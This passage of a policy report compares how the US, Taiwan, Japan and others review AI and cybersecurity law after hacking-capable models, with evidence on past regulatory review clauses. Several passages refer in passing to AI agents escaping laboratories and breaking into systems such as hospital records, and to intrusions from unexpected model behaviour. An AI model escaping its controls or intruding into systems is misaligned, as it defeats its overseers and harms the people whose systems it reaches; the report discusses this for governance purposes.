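Days later, on September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal cybersecurity controls, a team to check that the controls work, outside assessments, and a board committee to make sure any problems found get fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*, and presented it as a better option than regulation.

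The accord was given deadlines on December 3, when officials met the companies again. By December 31 the companies are to form the internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will stop models from entering other systems "in unexpected ways". Internal standards should be in place by January 31, 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments address the problem more directly than the June order did, but the companies write the standards, their own boards review compliance, and no one has identified a law that a company would break by missing a deadline.

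In July the administration was considering a stronger measure, an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. Members of Congress also introduced bills on testing before deployment and on shutting down the most powerful systems. None of these proposals appears to have become law.

### What happened to the 2023 order

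The June order contains no review date, no duty to report back and no expiry date. It directs officials to "develop and maintain" the hacking tests, which implies keeping them up to date, but it does not require anyone to assess whether 30 days is long enough, whether participation should stay voluntary, or whether the order has worked.

A review date would offer only limited protection, because a president can revoke an executive order at any time. President Joe Biden's order of October 30, 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. It set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations and told the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly. SB 53 later gave California's Department of Technology a similar duty of continuous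 review, but unlike that department, Commerce could change the threshold itself.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, days after returning to office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Congress did not vote, and nobody had to show that the reporting duty had failed. The revocation ended both the threshold and the duty to keep it current. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the government had to start again and ended up asking companies for access that they could decline to give.

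That flexibility also lets a president act quickly. Trump signed the June order 56 days after the Mythos announcement; by then, Britain's cybersecurity bill had been in Parliament for more than six months. Orders suit urgent work that agencies can do under their existing powers, such as setting up Gold Eagle, but they are a poor basis for a review that has to outlast the president who ordered it.

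### A law that expires

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 stays in force without any president's approval, but it expires unless Congress renews it. Suppose a bank discovers hackers using a new method to get into its network. Other banks would benefit from knowing, but the bank's lawyers might worry that a customer will sue over the shared data, or that regulators will treat the exchange between competitors as a breach of antitrust law. The act protects companies against these risks if they share "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures" under its rules. It also exempts what they give the government from freedom-of-information requests.

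Congress included a sunset clause that would end the law after ten years. Until a few months before the expiry date, most people expected a renewal, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025).

| Date | What happened | New expiry date | Length of extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The law expires | | |
| November 12, 2025 | A bill to reopen the government after a shutdown revives it | January 30, 2026 | 79 days |
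| January 30, 2026 | The law expires again | | |
| February 3, 2026 | A spending bill revives it | September 30, 2026 | 239 days |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill extends it before it can lapse | December 11, 2026 | 72 days |

The first lapse lasted 43 days and the second lasted four. The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). This helped companies that had kept sharing information without protection, but it couldn't undo the loss of any warnings that more cautious companies had withheld in October.

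Congress passed all three extensions as part of funding bills. The February extension changed only the expiry date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026). In September the House passed the stopgap bill 370 to 48, after the Senate had passed it 90 to 6, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*. Members were voting on whether to keep the government open, so the margins are weak evidence of their views on the sharing law.

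The main obstacle to a longer renewal has been Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants to add an amendment that would make it illegal for the government to pressure social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has two bipartisan bills that would extend the law to 2035, but says Paul will not let a long-term extension go forward. Peters has also accused Paul of confusing the law with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) links Paul's demand to his anger at the agency's efforts to influence what people could post about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

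Supporters of sunset clauses argue that an expiry date forces lawmakers to review a law, and this one did prompt some review. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, wrote a briefing on the expiring provisions and possible changes. A House committee unanimously approved a revised version of the law. The House then put a ten-year extension into its annual defence bill, with new definitions for AI, updated sharing procedures, and a requirement that the government be able to share threat data in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

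But none of that work had become law by early December 2026. The expiry date forced Congress to act, and the quickest way to do so was to change the date. The deadline also gave Paul something to bargain with. If the law had been permanent, with a duty to review it every ten years, his committee could still have ignored the review, but companies would have kept their protection.

The short extensions may have made a proper review harder. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that the fight had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy. He thought the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but wanted additions for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. He proposed renewing the law unchanged for a medium period to give lawmakers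 time to update it. That seems sensible, since 72 days is little time to rewrite a statute that many industries rely on.

### What the lapse did to sharing

There is little public evidence of how the lapse affected sharing. Companies could still share information, but Mayer Brown (2025) explained that only information shared before the expiry date stayed protected. Some businesses stopped sharing, and Cybersecurity Dive reported after the first renewal that they might not start again with another expiry date so close. It did not say how many businesses had stopped.

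Daniel said in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or existing ones from sharing more. His opinion is useful because he sees the exchanges directly, but his members had already joined a group set up for sharing. A hospital or a small water company deciding whether to share for the first time would be more likely to hold back, and he would be less likely to hear about it.

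The effect would be hard to measure even with good figures. Over the same year, the cybersecurity agency sent fewer alerts, and the federal standards institute began adding context to only some of the software flaws it lists. Daniel attributed both changes to cuts in staff and funding. A company that heard less from the government could not easily tell how much of the drop was due to the law.

Another lapse could do more harm than the first, because Gold Eagle, which Trump created by executive order in response to Mythos, relies on companies telling the government about flaws. Industry groups warned House leaders in July that another lapse would put the programme at risk, and said the administration itself had made this clear, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The programme still depends on a statute that Congress keeps renewing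 for a few months at a time.

On December 3 the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, began the process for a vote on a bill that would fund the government beyond December 11. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reported that the package may also include the defence bill, and that negotiators were still arguing about money for the war with Iran. The text was not yet public, so it was unclear whether the information-sharing law would be extended for ten years, for a few more months or not at all.

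### What the elections may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Paul will lose his position as committee chair. Peters is retiring, but the next most senior Democrat on the committee, Maggie Hassan, co-sponsors his bill to extend the law for ten years without changes. Democrats would still need Republican support, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. They would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

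The new majority could also subject the two executive orders to oversight from outside the administration, which they now lack. Committee chairs will be able to demand the list of state laws from the Commerce Department or call officials to explain the testing framework, though the classified parts may stay secret. Incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Party leaders have not decided whether to create a special committee on AI, and some of the chairs oppose one because it would take work away from them.

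## Taiwan and Japan: framework laws followed by scheduled revision

Taiwan and Japan have each passed a framework law on AI, a short statute that states principles and leaves the details for later. Taiwan's law gives the government two years to bring its other laws into line. Japan's law requires the government to write a national AI plan, which the government has promised to revise about once a year. By early December 2026, Japan had revised its plan once, partly because of Claude Mythos Preview, and Taiwan was still working out which laws needed to change. Neither appeared to have placed binding safety duties on the developers of models that can hack.

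### Taiwan's two-year deadline

Taiwan's AI Basic Act took effect on January 14, 2026, and has only 20 articles. Article 18 of the official text, the Presidential Office's *人工智慧基本法* (2026), requires the government to review the laws and administrative measures it is responsible for. If a law conflicts with the act, or if no law covers a subject, the government must finish enacting, amending or repealing what is needed within two years, which makes the deadline January 13, 2028.

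The wording on subjects that no law covers is valuable because it makes a missing law a defect that the government has to fix. Hong Kong's survey could easily overlook such a gap.

Ministries must judge their laws against seven principles, including security, privacy, transparency and accountability. The principles are so broad that two ministries could reach different conclusions about very similar laws.

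The act has no penalties, so most of its effect on companies will have to come through other laws. Chang Li-ching, a law professor who campaigned for the act, gave the example of self-driving cars in United Daily News' *讓風險治理變得清晰！AI基本法 要成為企業加速器* (2026). She said the act would not affect that industry directly, but traffic laws rewritten to fit the act would.

Each ministry reviews its own laws, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs gives the ministries a common method for assessing risks. The National Science and Technology Council is the lead authority for the act. According to the Taipei Times (2025), opposition parties wrote a lead authority into the act over the objections of the governing party, which argued that basic laws traditionally do not name one.

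The premier chairs a committee above them, whose members include academics, business representatives, ministers and local leaders. It must meet at least once a year and hold an extra meeting after an emergency or major event, though the act does not define a major event. The committee did not exist when Anthropic announced Mythos. It first met on June 23, when Premier Cho Jung-tai chose education, health care, finance and justice as the fields in which Taiwan would demonstrate its own AI, according to the Central News Agency's *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (2026).

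### What applies until the laws change

Under Article 18, a ministry that has not yet changed its laws must fill any gap by interpretation, consulting the National Science and Technology Council and applying the AI Basic Act's own provisions. If two laws conflict, Article 11 gives priority to the reading that helps new technology and services, provided that reading is consistent with the seven principles.

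An old outsourcing rule could be read as forbidding banks to use an AI service that a newer AI rule seems to allow. Under Article 11, officials would resolve the conflict in the bank's favour unless the service would breach a principle such as security. This lets them settle such questions immediately, but it leans towards permission, and the outcome depends heavily on how seriously they take the seven principles.

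Officials can do little about hacking by interpreting existing law, because only the legislature can create a crime. Article 358 of Taiwan's Criminal Code covers breaking into a computer by exploiting a flaw, which these models can do. But the code punishes only intentional acts unless a provision expressly covers negligence, so an intrusion that nobody intended raises the same difficulty as it does under the American statute.

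### 147 uses of AI

Taiwan's digital ministry published its AI risk framework on July 7, 2026. The framework has 20 subcategories of risk in three groups: flaws in the technology, problems in how people use it, and harm to society and the environment. The Central News Agency's *數發部公告AI風險分類框架* (2026) reports that ministries use the framework to assess how AI is applied in their fields and then check the relevant laws.

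They do this in an online system, where an official describes a use of AI, identifies its risks, assesses them and chooses a response. A use counts as high-risk if it could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. The ministry should then make the businesses it oversees label the product clearly, and there must be a way to compensate victims, such as insurance.

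By September the system contained 147 uses, according to United Daily News' *數發部AI風險檢核系統 協助各部會盤點法規調適* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many laws the ministries have checked. Eight bodies are going first, including the justice and transport ministries and the financial regulator. The labour ministry, which started in December 2025, is ahead of the others and already drafting guidelines.

| Step | Date | Days left before the deadline |
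|---|---|---|
| The act takes effect | January 14, 2026 | 729 |
| The cabinet adopts a plan for carrying it out | May 21, 2026 | 602 |
| The digital ministry publishes the risk framework | July 7, 2026 | 555 |
| Eight bodies are due to finish their risk assessments | End of 2026 | 378 |
| Ministries are due to finish a first check of their laws | End of June 2027 | 197 |
| Deadline for changing the laws | January 13, 2028 | 0 |

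On this timetable, the checking takes almost three quarters of the two years. Ministries that finish early can start drafting sooner, but the rest will have about six and a half months to write their bills and get them through the legislature.

The method works well for ordinary products but much less well for hacking. A hospital's use of an AI agent to book appointments will appear in the system, because the health ministry oversees hospitals. An agent that escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into the hospital's records might never be recorded, because this is not a use of AI in any Taiwanese ministry's field.

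Hou Yi-hsiu, the deputy digital minister, said that the framework applies to AI agents and that some of its entries already involve them. Her ministry hopes to cover agents in its guidelines for government use of AI, but she thought the wider problem needed common international standards. In March the ministry's first priorities for new rules were web crawlers and labels on AI-generated images, according to the Liberty Times' *《AI基本法》上路！數發部推雙軸策略* (2026). An official said then that the ministry preferred to issue guidance and seek social consensus before turning to penalties.

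Article 17 could help people harmed by escaped agents, because it requires the government to write rules on who is liable for high-risk uses of AI. It exempts research that has not yet led to a real application, but not testing in a real environment. A victim could therefore argue, as the Commission could under the EU's AI Act, that the research exemption does not cover an escaped agent. That argument will have little force until the government writes the liability rules.

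### If Taiwan misses the date

The act has no penalty for missing the deadline. Legislators could question the premier, and the Control Yuan, a separate branch of government that investigates official failings, could demand corrections. But the old laws would stay in force, and ministries could keep filling gaps by interpretation, because that power lasts until the laws change. This is less disruptive for the public than a sunset clause, but it makes it easier for a ministry to miss the deadline.

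The date is awkward because Taiwan's next presidential and legislative elections are due in early 2028, and any bill the legislature has not passed by the end of its term lapses. A ministry that introduces a difficult bill in late 2027 may have to start again with a new legislature.

A ministry could also meet the deadline without changing much. Hou described the first check as a way to find out whether existing laws are adequate and whether guidelines or amendments are needed. A ministry that finds its laws adequate and issues a guideline will probably count as having complied. The deadline guarantees a decision about each law, but that decision may lead only to soft law such as guidelines.

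Article 18 does not require a second review after 2028. The act requires the government to keep reviewing its rules on opening, sharing and reusing data, but it sets no such recurring duty for the laws that govern what AI systems do.

### Japan's plan and the Prime Minister's headquarters

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on May 28, 2025. Its full name is the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology, and it mainly aims to encourage AI. The Japanese text requires businesses that use AI to co-operate with government measures but sets no penalty for refusing. Under Article 16, the government collects information on AI, analyses cases in which misuse has harmed people's rights, and can then give companies guidance and advice.

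The detail is in the AI Basic Plan, which the act requires the government to draw up and the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters prepares. The Prime Minister leads the headquarters and every cabinet minister is a member, according to an outline by Japan's Cabinet Office (2025). Because the headquarters and the cabinet have nearly the same members, they can approve a plan quickly. The headquarters settled the draft of the second plan on July 10, 2026, and the cabinet adopted it four days later.

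In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026, official translation), the government promises to revise the plan "in principle annually". That promise is part of the plan, so a later cabinet could drop it from the next edition.

The act's own review clause is weaker because it sets no date. It requires the government to examine how the act is working, taking account of international trends and changes in society, and to act on the results if it considers this necessary. Without a deadline, the government could keep postponing the examination, which the European Commission cannot do under Article 112 of the EU's AI Act because that article sets dates for its reviews.

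### The revision of July 2026

Japan's cabinet adopted the first plan on December 23, 2025, and replaced it after 203 days. Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* attributes the early revision to rapid innovation, including Claude Mythos. The second plan came 98 days after Anthropic announced the model.

Japan's revised AI Basic Plan puts much more emphasis on crisis management than the first, according to Japanese newspapers quoted in United Daily News' *日本修訂AI基本計畫 著重危機管理與主權AI* (2026). In it, the government warns that AI agents could find flaws, plan an attack and carry it out by themselves. Its main response is to use the same kind of model for defence, as in Project Glasswing. Officials are to use frontier AI to search important government systems for flaws, warn operators of critical infrastructure, and urge software companies to find and fix flaws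 sooner. These measures are part of a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield.

The government will start with finance, among other fields, and intends to copy what works there in other industries. Finance is a sensible place to start because the Financial Services Agency, which supervises banks and insurers, can already inspect a bank and order it to improve. The agency could therefore insist that banks repair flaws faster without any new AI law. But the plan spreads the cybersecurity work over 12 ministries and agencies, with the Cabinet Secretariat in the lead, and sets no deadline for the financial measures or target for how quickly banks should repair flaws.

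Japan's parliament also passed a law on active cyber defence in May 2025, almost a year before the Mythos announcement. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report intrusions and lets the government analyse some communications data for signs of an attack. Police and the Self-Defense Forces can break into a server used for a serious attack and disable it, normally with prior approval from an independent commission. The law is taking effect in stages, with full operation planned for 2027.

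The power to disable a server under Japan's active cyber defence law could be useful against an escaped AI agent, because it is meant to stop harm and does not depend on convicting anyone. It would be harder to use if the agent were running on an American company's computers, since Japan would presumably contact the company first. The law does not require developers to prevent an escape, and neither do the critical infrastructure laws in Hong Kong and Singapore.

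In the plan, the government also promises to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute so that it can test frontier models. Ministries are supposed to use the institute's results when they write rules. The headquarters will collect information about incidents and encourage ministries to "voluntarily inspect and review" their AI rules, including the AI Promotion Act, though ministries can ignore the encouragement. This arrangement resembles Australia's policy of having regulators report gaps to a central institute, except that Japan's information goes to a body led by the Prime Minister.

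The quick revision left outsiders little time to comment. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, complained that the public had less than a week to comment on the draft and asked for about a month. It had made the same complaint about an earlier set of AI guidelines. The consultation was voluntary, so the government broke no rule, but a plan that changes every year needs a better consultation routine. Even with a month's delay, the new plan would have been ready by mid-August.

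### From the plan to an amended law

On the day the headquarters settled the draft, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said the government would review the AI Promotion Act and related rules so that it could evaluate highly capable AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The act's review clause sets no date, so the government could have started this review earlier, but it did so only when it revised the plan.

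A working group of seven experts was due to meet for the first time on October 28 to discuss legal changes, including amendments to the act. Its task is to address the danger to people's lives if highly capable AI is misused or behaves unexpectedly, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). The summer's intrusions all involved unexpected behaviour, so this group has a clearer mandate to consider escaped agents than anyone in Taiwan's review.

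A separate council, chaired by Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, is preparing wider regulatory reforms. It met on October 22, and its agenda includes the AI Promotion Act and contracts made by AI agents. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合* (2026), the government asked companies to report by October 30 any rules that obstruct them, but it will not work out how to strengthen its oversight of AI until after the new year. Companies will mostly report rules they find too strict, so the council may begin with a one-sided list.

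Some of the government's advisers wanted a broader approach. In June, seven members of Japan's Council for Regulatory Reform (2026) called for constant and rapid review of regulation, including new or stricter rules where the risks justified them.

The council's interim conclusions are due by the end of 2026, and the third edition of the plan is due around June 2027. If the government decides to amend the act, parliament will still have to pass a bill.

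### A deadline or a yearly revision

| | Taiwan's deadline | Japan's yearly revision |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Article 18 of the AI Basic Act | A promise in the plan |
| What officials must produce | New, amended or repealed laws, and better administrative measures | A new edition of the plan |
| Who must follow the result | Anyone a changed law covers, including companies | Mainly ministries and agencies |
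| Next date | January 13, 2028 | Around June 2027 |
| What happens afterwards | No second review of the laws | Another revision about a year later |

So far, Japan's method has worked better than Taiwan's for responding to models that can hack. Taiwan fixed its deadline three months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and did not change the deadline or what ministries had to check after the announcement. Japan rewrote its plan and told officials to start looking for flaws. The revision worked because the people who wrote the plan also run the ministries that have to carry it out.

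Taiwan's method could achieve more than Japan's in the end. If Taiwan's legislature passed a law before January 2028 requiring companies to report escaped agents, a company that hid an incident could face a penalty. Japan's cabinet could put the same duty in every edition of its plan, but a company could still refuse to report because the plan cannot create offences or fines. Revising the plan every year also makes it easy to postpone a hard decision to the next edition.

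The timing of new risks matters too. If a dangerous ability appears in March 2028, Taiwan's review will have ended two months earlier, and Article 18 will not require the government to review its laws again. Japan should have a new plan within about 15 months if it keeps to its schedule.

The two methods would work well together. Taiwan could make the Article 18 review recur every two years, and Japan could put a date in the review clause of its AI Promotion Act. Japan's change would be easier to make because its working group is already discussing amendments to that act.

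## What older review and expiry clauses achieved

Taiwan's deadline and Japan's yearly plan are too new to judge, but governments have promised for decades to review laws in other fields. Auditors and researchers in the EU, Britain and the United States have counted how often officials kept those promises. Most of the reviews they looked for were late or never happened, and many that found a fault led to no change. A few programmes did much better, usually because a specific statute required the review and someone outside the department pressed for it.

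### Late reviews in the EU

The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) covers 133 reviews from 2013 to 2016 by four European Commission departments (environment, industry, home affairs and health). The auditors also read 34 newer laws in the same fields and found review clauses in 32 of them, so EU lawmakers routinely asked for reviews.

The Commission was much less reliable at delivering the reviews on time. Of the 85 reviews the auditors checked for punctuality, 69 were late. The average delay was just over a year, and more than 16 months for the fullest evaluations. Some delays had a good reason, such as member states taking too long to apply a law or send in data, but the Commission rarely explained them. The clauses were often vague, and their requirements varied. One required an evaluation after three years, while another required only a simpler report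 on implementation after ten.

When the Commission finished a review, it usually stated what should happen next, giving a clear outcome in 79 of 88 cases. But of 77 reports sent to the European Parliament and the Council, Parliament reacted directly to only 17 within six months and the Council to 27. The auditors accepted that both institutions might use a report later or in another setting. Still, officials have little reason to hurry with the next report if the legislature asks for one and then leaves it off the agenda.

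Car emissions are the worst example. In November 2013 the Commission acknowledged in a review that the official test might not represent real driving, so cars could pollute more on the road than the limits allowed. Two months later it published an impact assessment for a new proposal on vehicle emissions without taking this finding into account. The review had identified the weak test almost two years before the Volkswagen diesel scandal broke in September 2015, though it had not uncovered the cheating software.

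The Commission has since become better at evaluating a law before proposing to change it. It did so in 72% of relevant cases in 2021 and almost 90% in 2022, according to *Are regulations achieving their objectives?* (Gibson and Kenche, 2023). These figures don't measure whether evaluations were on time. Officials may also evaluate the old law while preparing the new one, and if they have already decided to change the law, they are not in a good position to judge whether it needs changing. In 2022 the Commission completed only eight standalone evaluations, compared with 70 impact assessments.

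### Britain's five-year reviews

British ministers who regulate business by delegated legislation must either include a review clause or explain why one would not be appropriate. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an official watchdog that checks the evidence behind regulations, explains in its guidance that officials should normally complete the first review within five years and repeat it every five years (RPC, 2025). Ministers can usually leave out the clause if they expect the effect on business to be less than £5 million a year.

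Since 2018, departments have completed fewer than 40% of these reviews on time, according to Gibson and Kenche. Gibson chairs the RPC, so he has an interest in departments taking its work seriously, but the National Audit Office also found delays, reporting in 2023 that the environment department alone had a backlog of 63 reviews. Departments face no penalty for missing a deadline. Someone could ask a court to enforce the duty, but hardly anyone has both the money and a reason to sue.

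In April 2025 the RPC began naming the departments with overdue reviews. In all, 85 reviews were overdue, and RPC (2025) published the worst departments' promises to catch up. The total fell to 47 by December and was still 47 the following May, according to RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026).

| Department | What it promised in spring 2025 | Overdue reviews in May 2026 |
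|---|---|---|
| Transport | Finish by the end of June 2025 | 9 |
| Housing | Reduce the backlog, with no date | 6 |
| Business | Finish by July 2025 | 5 |
| Energy | Finish most by autumn 2025 | 5 |
| Science and technology | Finish by April 2026 | 4 |
| Health | Finish as soon as possible | 3 |
| Treasury | Finish "in due course" | 3 |
| Environment | Finish at the earliest opportunity | 1 |

Publicity seems to have helped. The transport department missed its deadline, but it had more than 40% of the original 85 overdue reviews and has since cleared about three quarters of its backlog. The environment department did even better, after its minister had admitted to Parliament that the delays were unacceptable. But new reviews keep falling due. Four of the business department's five late reviews had become overdue since December. The science and technology department, which wrote Britain's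 cybersecurity bill, was also behind.

A completed review may not lead to any action. RPC's *From review to reform* (2026) says the committee has seen many cases in which a review made a well-supported recommendation to amend a regulation and the department did nothing. It gives no count, so it is hard to tell how common this is. The committee wants every such recommendation to have a named official, a timetable and a way to track progress. That would take little effort, and Parliament would at least know whom to ask about each recommendation.

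Sometimes ministers decide before the review is ready. In February 2021 they chose to raise England's charge for plastic carrier bags from 5p to 10p and extend it to small shops. The review of the 5p charge was supposed to inform that choice but came three months later, so it played no part, and the Regulatory Policy Committee rated it not fit for purpose. The higher charge may well have been a good idea anyway.

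Australia has done much better with its reviews of regulations. It requires fewer of them, mainly for rules that have a large effect on the economy or that ministers introduced without a proper assessment. Its Office of Impact Analysis publishes a list of the reviews that are due, and the prime minister presses ministers who are late. Gibson and Kenche report that departments complete close to 100% of the required reviews. The prime minister's pressure can't be the only reason, since the smaller workload must also help.

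### Ten-year reviews in the United States

In 1980 Congress passed the Regulatory Flexibility Act to protect small businesses, local governments and other small organisations from needless burdens. Section 610 requires federal agencies to review a rule within ten years if it has a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities". Congress did not define "significant" or "substantial", so each agency largely decides which rules it must review.

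Many agencies decided that they had very few rules to review. When the Small Business Administration asked at least 83 agencies about their plans in 1992, 55 replied, and only 13 of those had published the plan the act required. Most of the others said none of their rules had a large enough effect. Some argued that the burden came from the statute behind a rule, not the rule itself. Others asked whether amending a rule would restart the ten-year clock. If it did, an agency could avoid review forever by making a small change every nine years.

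*Reexamining Rules*, a 2008 Congressional Research Service report, used the government's twice-yearly agenda of planned rules to estimate how many reviews took place. The June 2004 edition of the agenda listed 416 planned actions that could affect many small organisations, but only 35 notices of upcoming section 610 reviews. The December edition listed 408 such actions and 31 notices, and most of those notices had already appeared in June. The report concluded that agencies were probably reviewing less than 10% of the rules that affected small organisations.

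This estimate is rough because the 416 actions were new or forthcoming, whereas the rules due for review in 2004 dated from about 1994, and nobody had a full list of them. But several agencies had been planning dozens of such rules for years and announced no reviews, so a more accurate count would probably not have been much more encouraging.

Later figures are similar. *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had listed 388 completed actions affecting small organisations since late 1998. Since 1997, the agency had reviewed, or begun reviewing, only 46 rules. Some of the 388 were too recent to be due for review, and others may not have met the test in section 610. The act has no penalty for a missed review. Small businesses have been able to sue over section 610 since 1996, but the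 think tank found no case of one doing so.

In 2007, Congress's auditors reported on more than 1,300 reviews that nine agencies had completed between 2001 and 2006. Reviews the agencies chose to do led to changes more often than compulsory ones. An agency that volunteers to review a rule often wants to change it already, while compulsory reviews also cover rules that work well. Legal duties are still useful, especially for rules an agency would prefer to leave alone.

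### Five programmes that learned

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that practised "planned adaptation". To qualify, a programme had to commit in advance to re-examining a policy from scratch and make a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that purpose.

The researchers collected 32 initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, using a survey by two government lawyers and asking officials and other specialists. Only five qualified. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any had been carried out. In some programmes, agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff did not know of anyone using the studies to change those rules.

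McCray and colleagues acknowledged that they may have missed some good programmes because they relied on informal inquiries. But they were looking for programmes that worked and found only five, which suggests that such programmes were rare. The five covered air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutritional standards for people and for animals.

Air pollution is the best developed of them. Congress requires the EPA to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. The process works like this:

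1. EPA scientists summarise the current research on a pollutant's effects on health.
2. A committee of outside specialists checks that the summary is accurate and up to date.
3. EPA policy staff consider whether the standard should change and advise the head of the agency, who decides.

Separating the second and third steps makes it harder for officials to distort the science to fit a decision they have already made. Congress also paid for ten years of research on airborne particles, timed to inform the coming reviews. The EPA first regulated all suspended particles together. It later focused on particles smaller than 10 micrometres, then added a limit for those smaller than 2.5, as studies linked the smallest ones most strongly to illness. If the reviews had covered only whether the original limit was too high or too low, the EPA could have missed that it was measuring the wrong thing. Reviews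 of the computing thresholds in AI law carry the same risk if they consider only where to set the number.

The EPA often missed the five-year deadline and started several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed. Unlike with section 610, somebody usually has the money and the motive to enforce the deadline, because the air standards affect so many people and companies.

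### How often to look again

*Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021), a draft report for a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, describes the drawbacks of periodic review as well as its benefits. Staff who review an old rule can't spend that time on a new problem, and what they find may embarrass their agency. Companies face uncertainty if the rules may change again, and some may resist complying in the hope that the next review will relax them.

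A rule that stays the same while the world changes becomes less suitable over time. A planned review can also make a rule easier to pass, because opponents know they will get another chance to argue against it. Bennear and Wiener therefore expect repeated review to help most where science, technology or social conditions are changing quickly and the cost of reviewing is low. *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), their summary of the argument in The Regulatory Review, adds that periodic review is not warranted in every case.

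A calculation illustrates the trade-off between the cost of reviews and the harm from outdated rules. Suppose a review costs £1 million and brings a rule fully up to date. The yearly harm from the rule becoming outdated then rises steadily from zero, by *g* million pounds each year. With reviews every *T* years, the average yearly cost in millions of pounds is 1/*T* for the reviews plus *gT*/2 for the harm. This total is lowest when *T* is the square root of 2/*g*.

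| Time between reviews | Yearly cost if harm grows slowly (*g* = 0.5) | Yearly cost if harm grows four times as fast (*g* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | £1.45 million | £5.2 million |
| 2 years | £1 million | £2.5 million |
| 1 year | £1.25 million | £2 million |
| 6 months | £2.13 million | £2.5 million |

A review every two years is best in the slow case, and a review every year is best in the fast case. Reviewing every five years costs 45% more than the best choice in the slow case and 160% more in the fast case. These numbers are invented, and the assumption that every review fixes the rule is optimistic, given the British record. If nobody acts on the findings, the government pays for the reviews and the harm keeps growing.

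Bennear and Wiener also compiled a database of American review programmes and interviewed officials. Their preliminary finding was that agencies are more likely to carry out reviews when a statute specifically requires them and when the agency makes evaluation a normal part of its work. The evidence from air pollution and section 610 fits this finding well. Both duties are statutory, but the air pollution duty names particular standards, while section 610 covers a vague class of rules across the whole government.

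Bennear and Wiener (2021) argue in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* that progress has been slow partly because governments give reviews to institutions that don't suit the reviews' goals. A review might aim to remove obsolete rules, improve useful ones, or learn how to predict the effects of future rules. A department can probably spot its own obsolete rules, but it has less reason to publicise its bad predictions.

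### Broad wording and legal certainty

Legislators sometimes try to avoid repeated revision by writing a law broadly enough to cover whatever comes next. In *Adaptive Regulation*, Schrepel (2026) thinks this fails when technology undermines the basic idea behind a law. His main example is the EU's AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as education or policing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the model behind it could give medical advice, write stories or produce computer code. Even the most flexible reading of the draft could not assign such a model to one purpose, so legislators added a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

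They could do this easily only because the act had not yet passed. Schrepel believes that if it had passed earlier, its structure would have become difficult to change before these models became commercially important. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since the EU passed the Digital Omnibus fairly quickly, but replacing a law's organising idea would probably take much longer.

Schrepel also addresses the main legal objection, which is that if officials can change rules whenever they like, people can't tell what the law will require and officials may enforce it arbitrarily. He proposes settling in advance how a law will change. A company can then plan around the procedure even if it can't predict the outcome. He asks whether a law provides for monitoring its effects, specifies what should prompt a revision, sets out a procedure for making it, and makes an institution responsible for learning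 from the results.

### Laws that expire unless renewed

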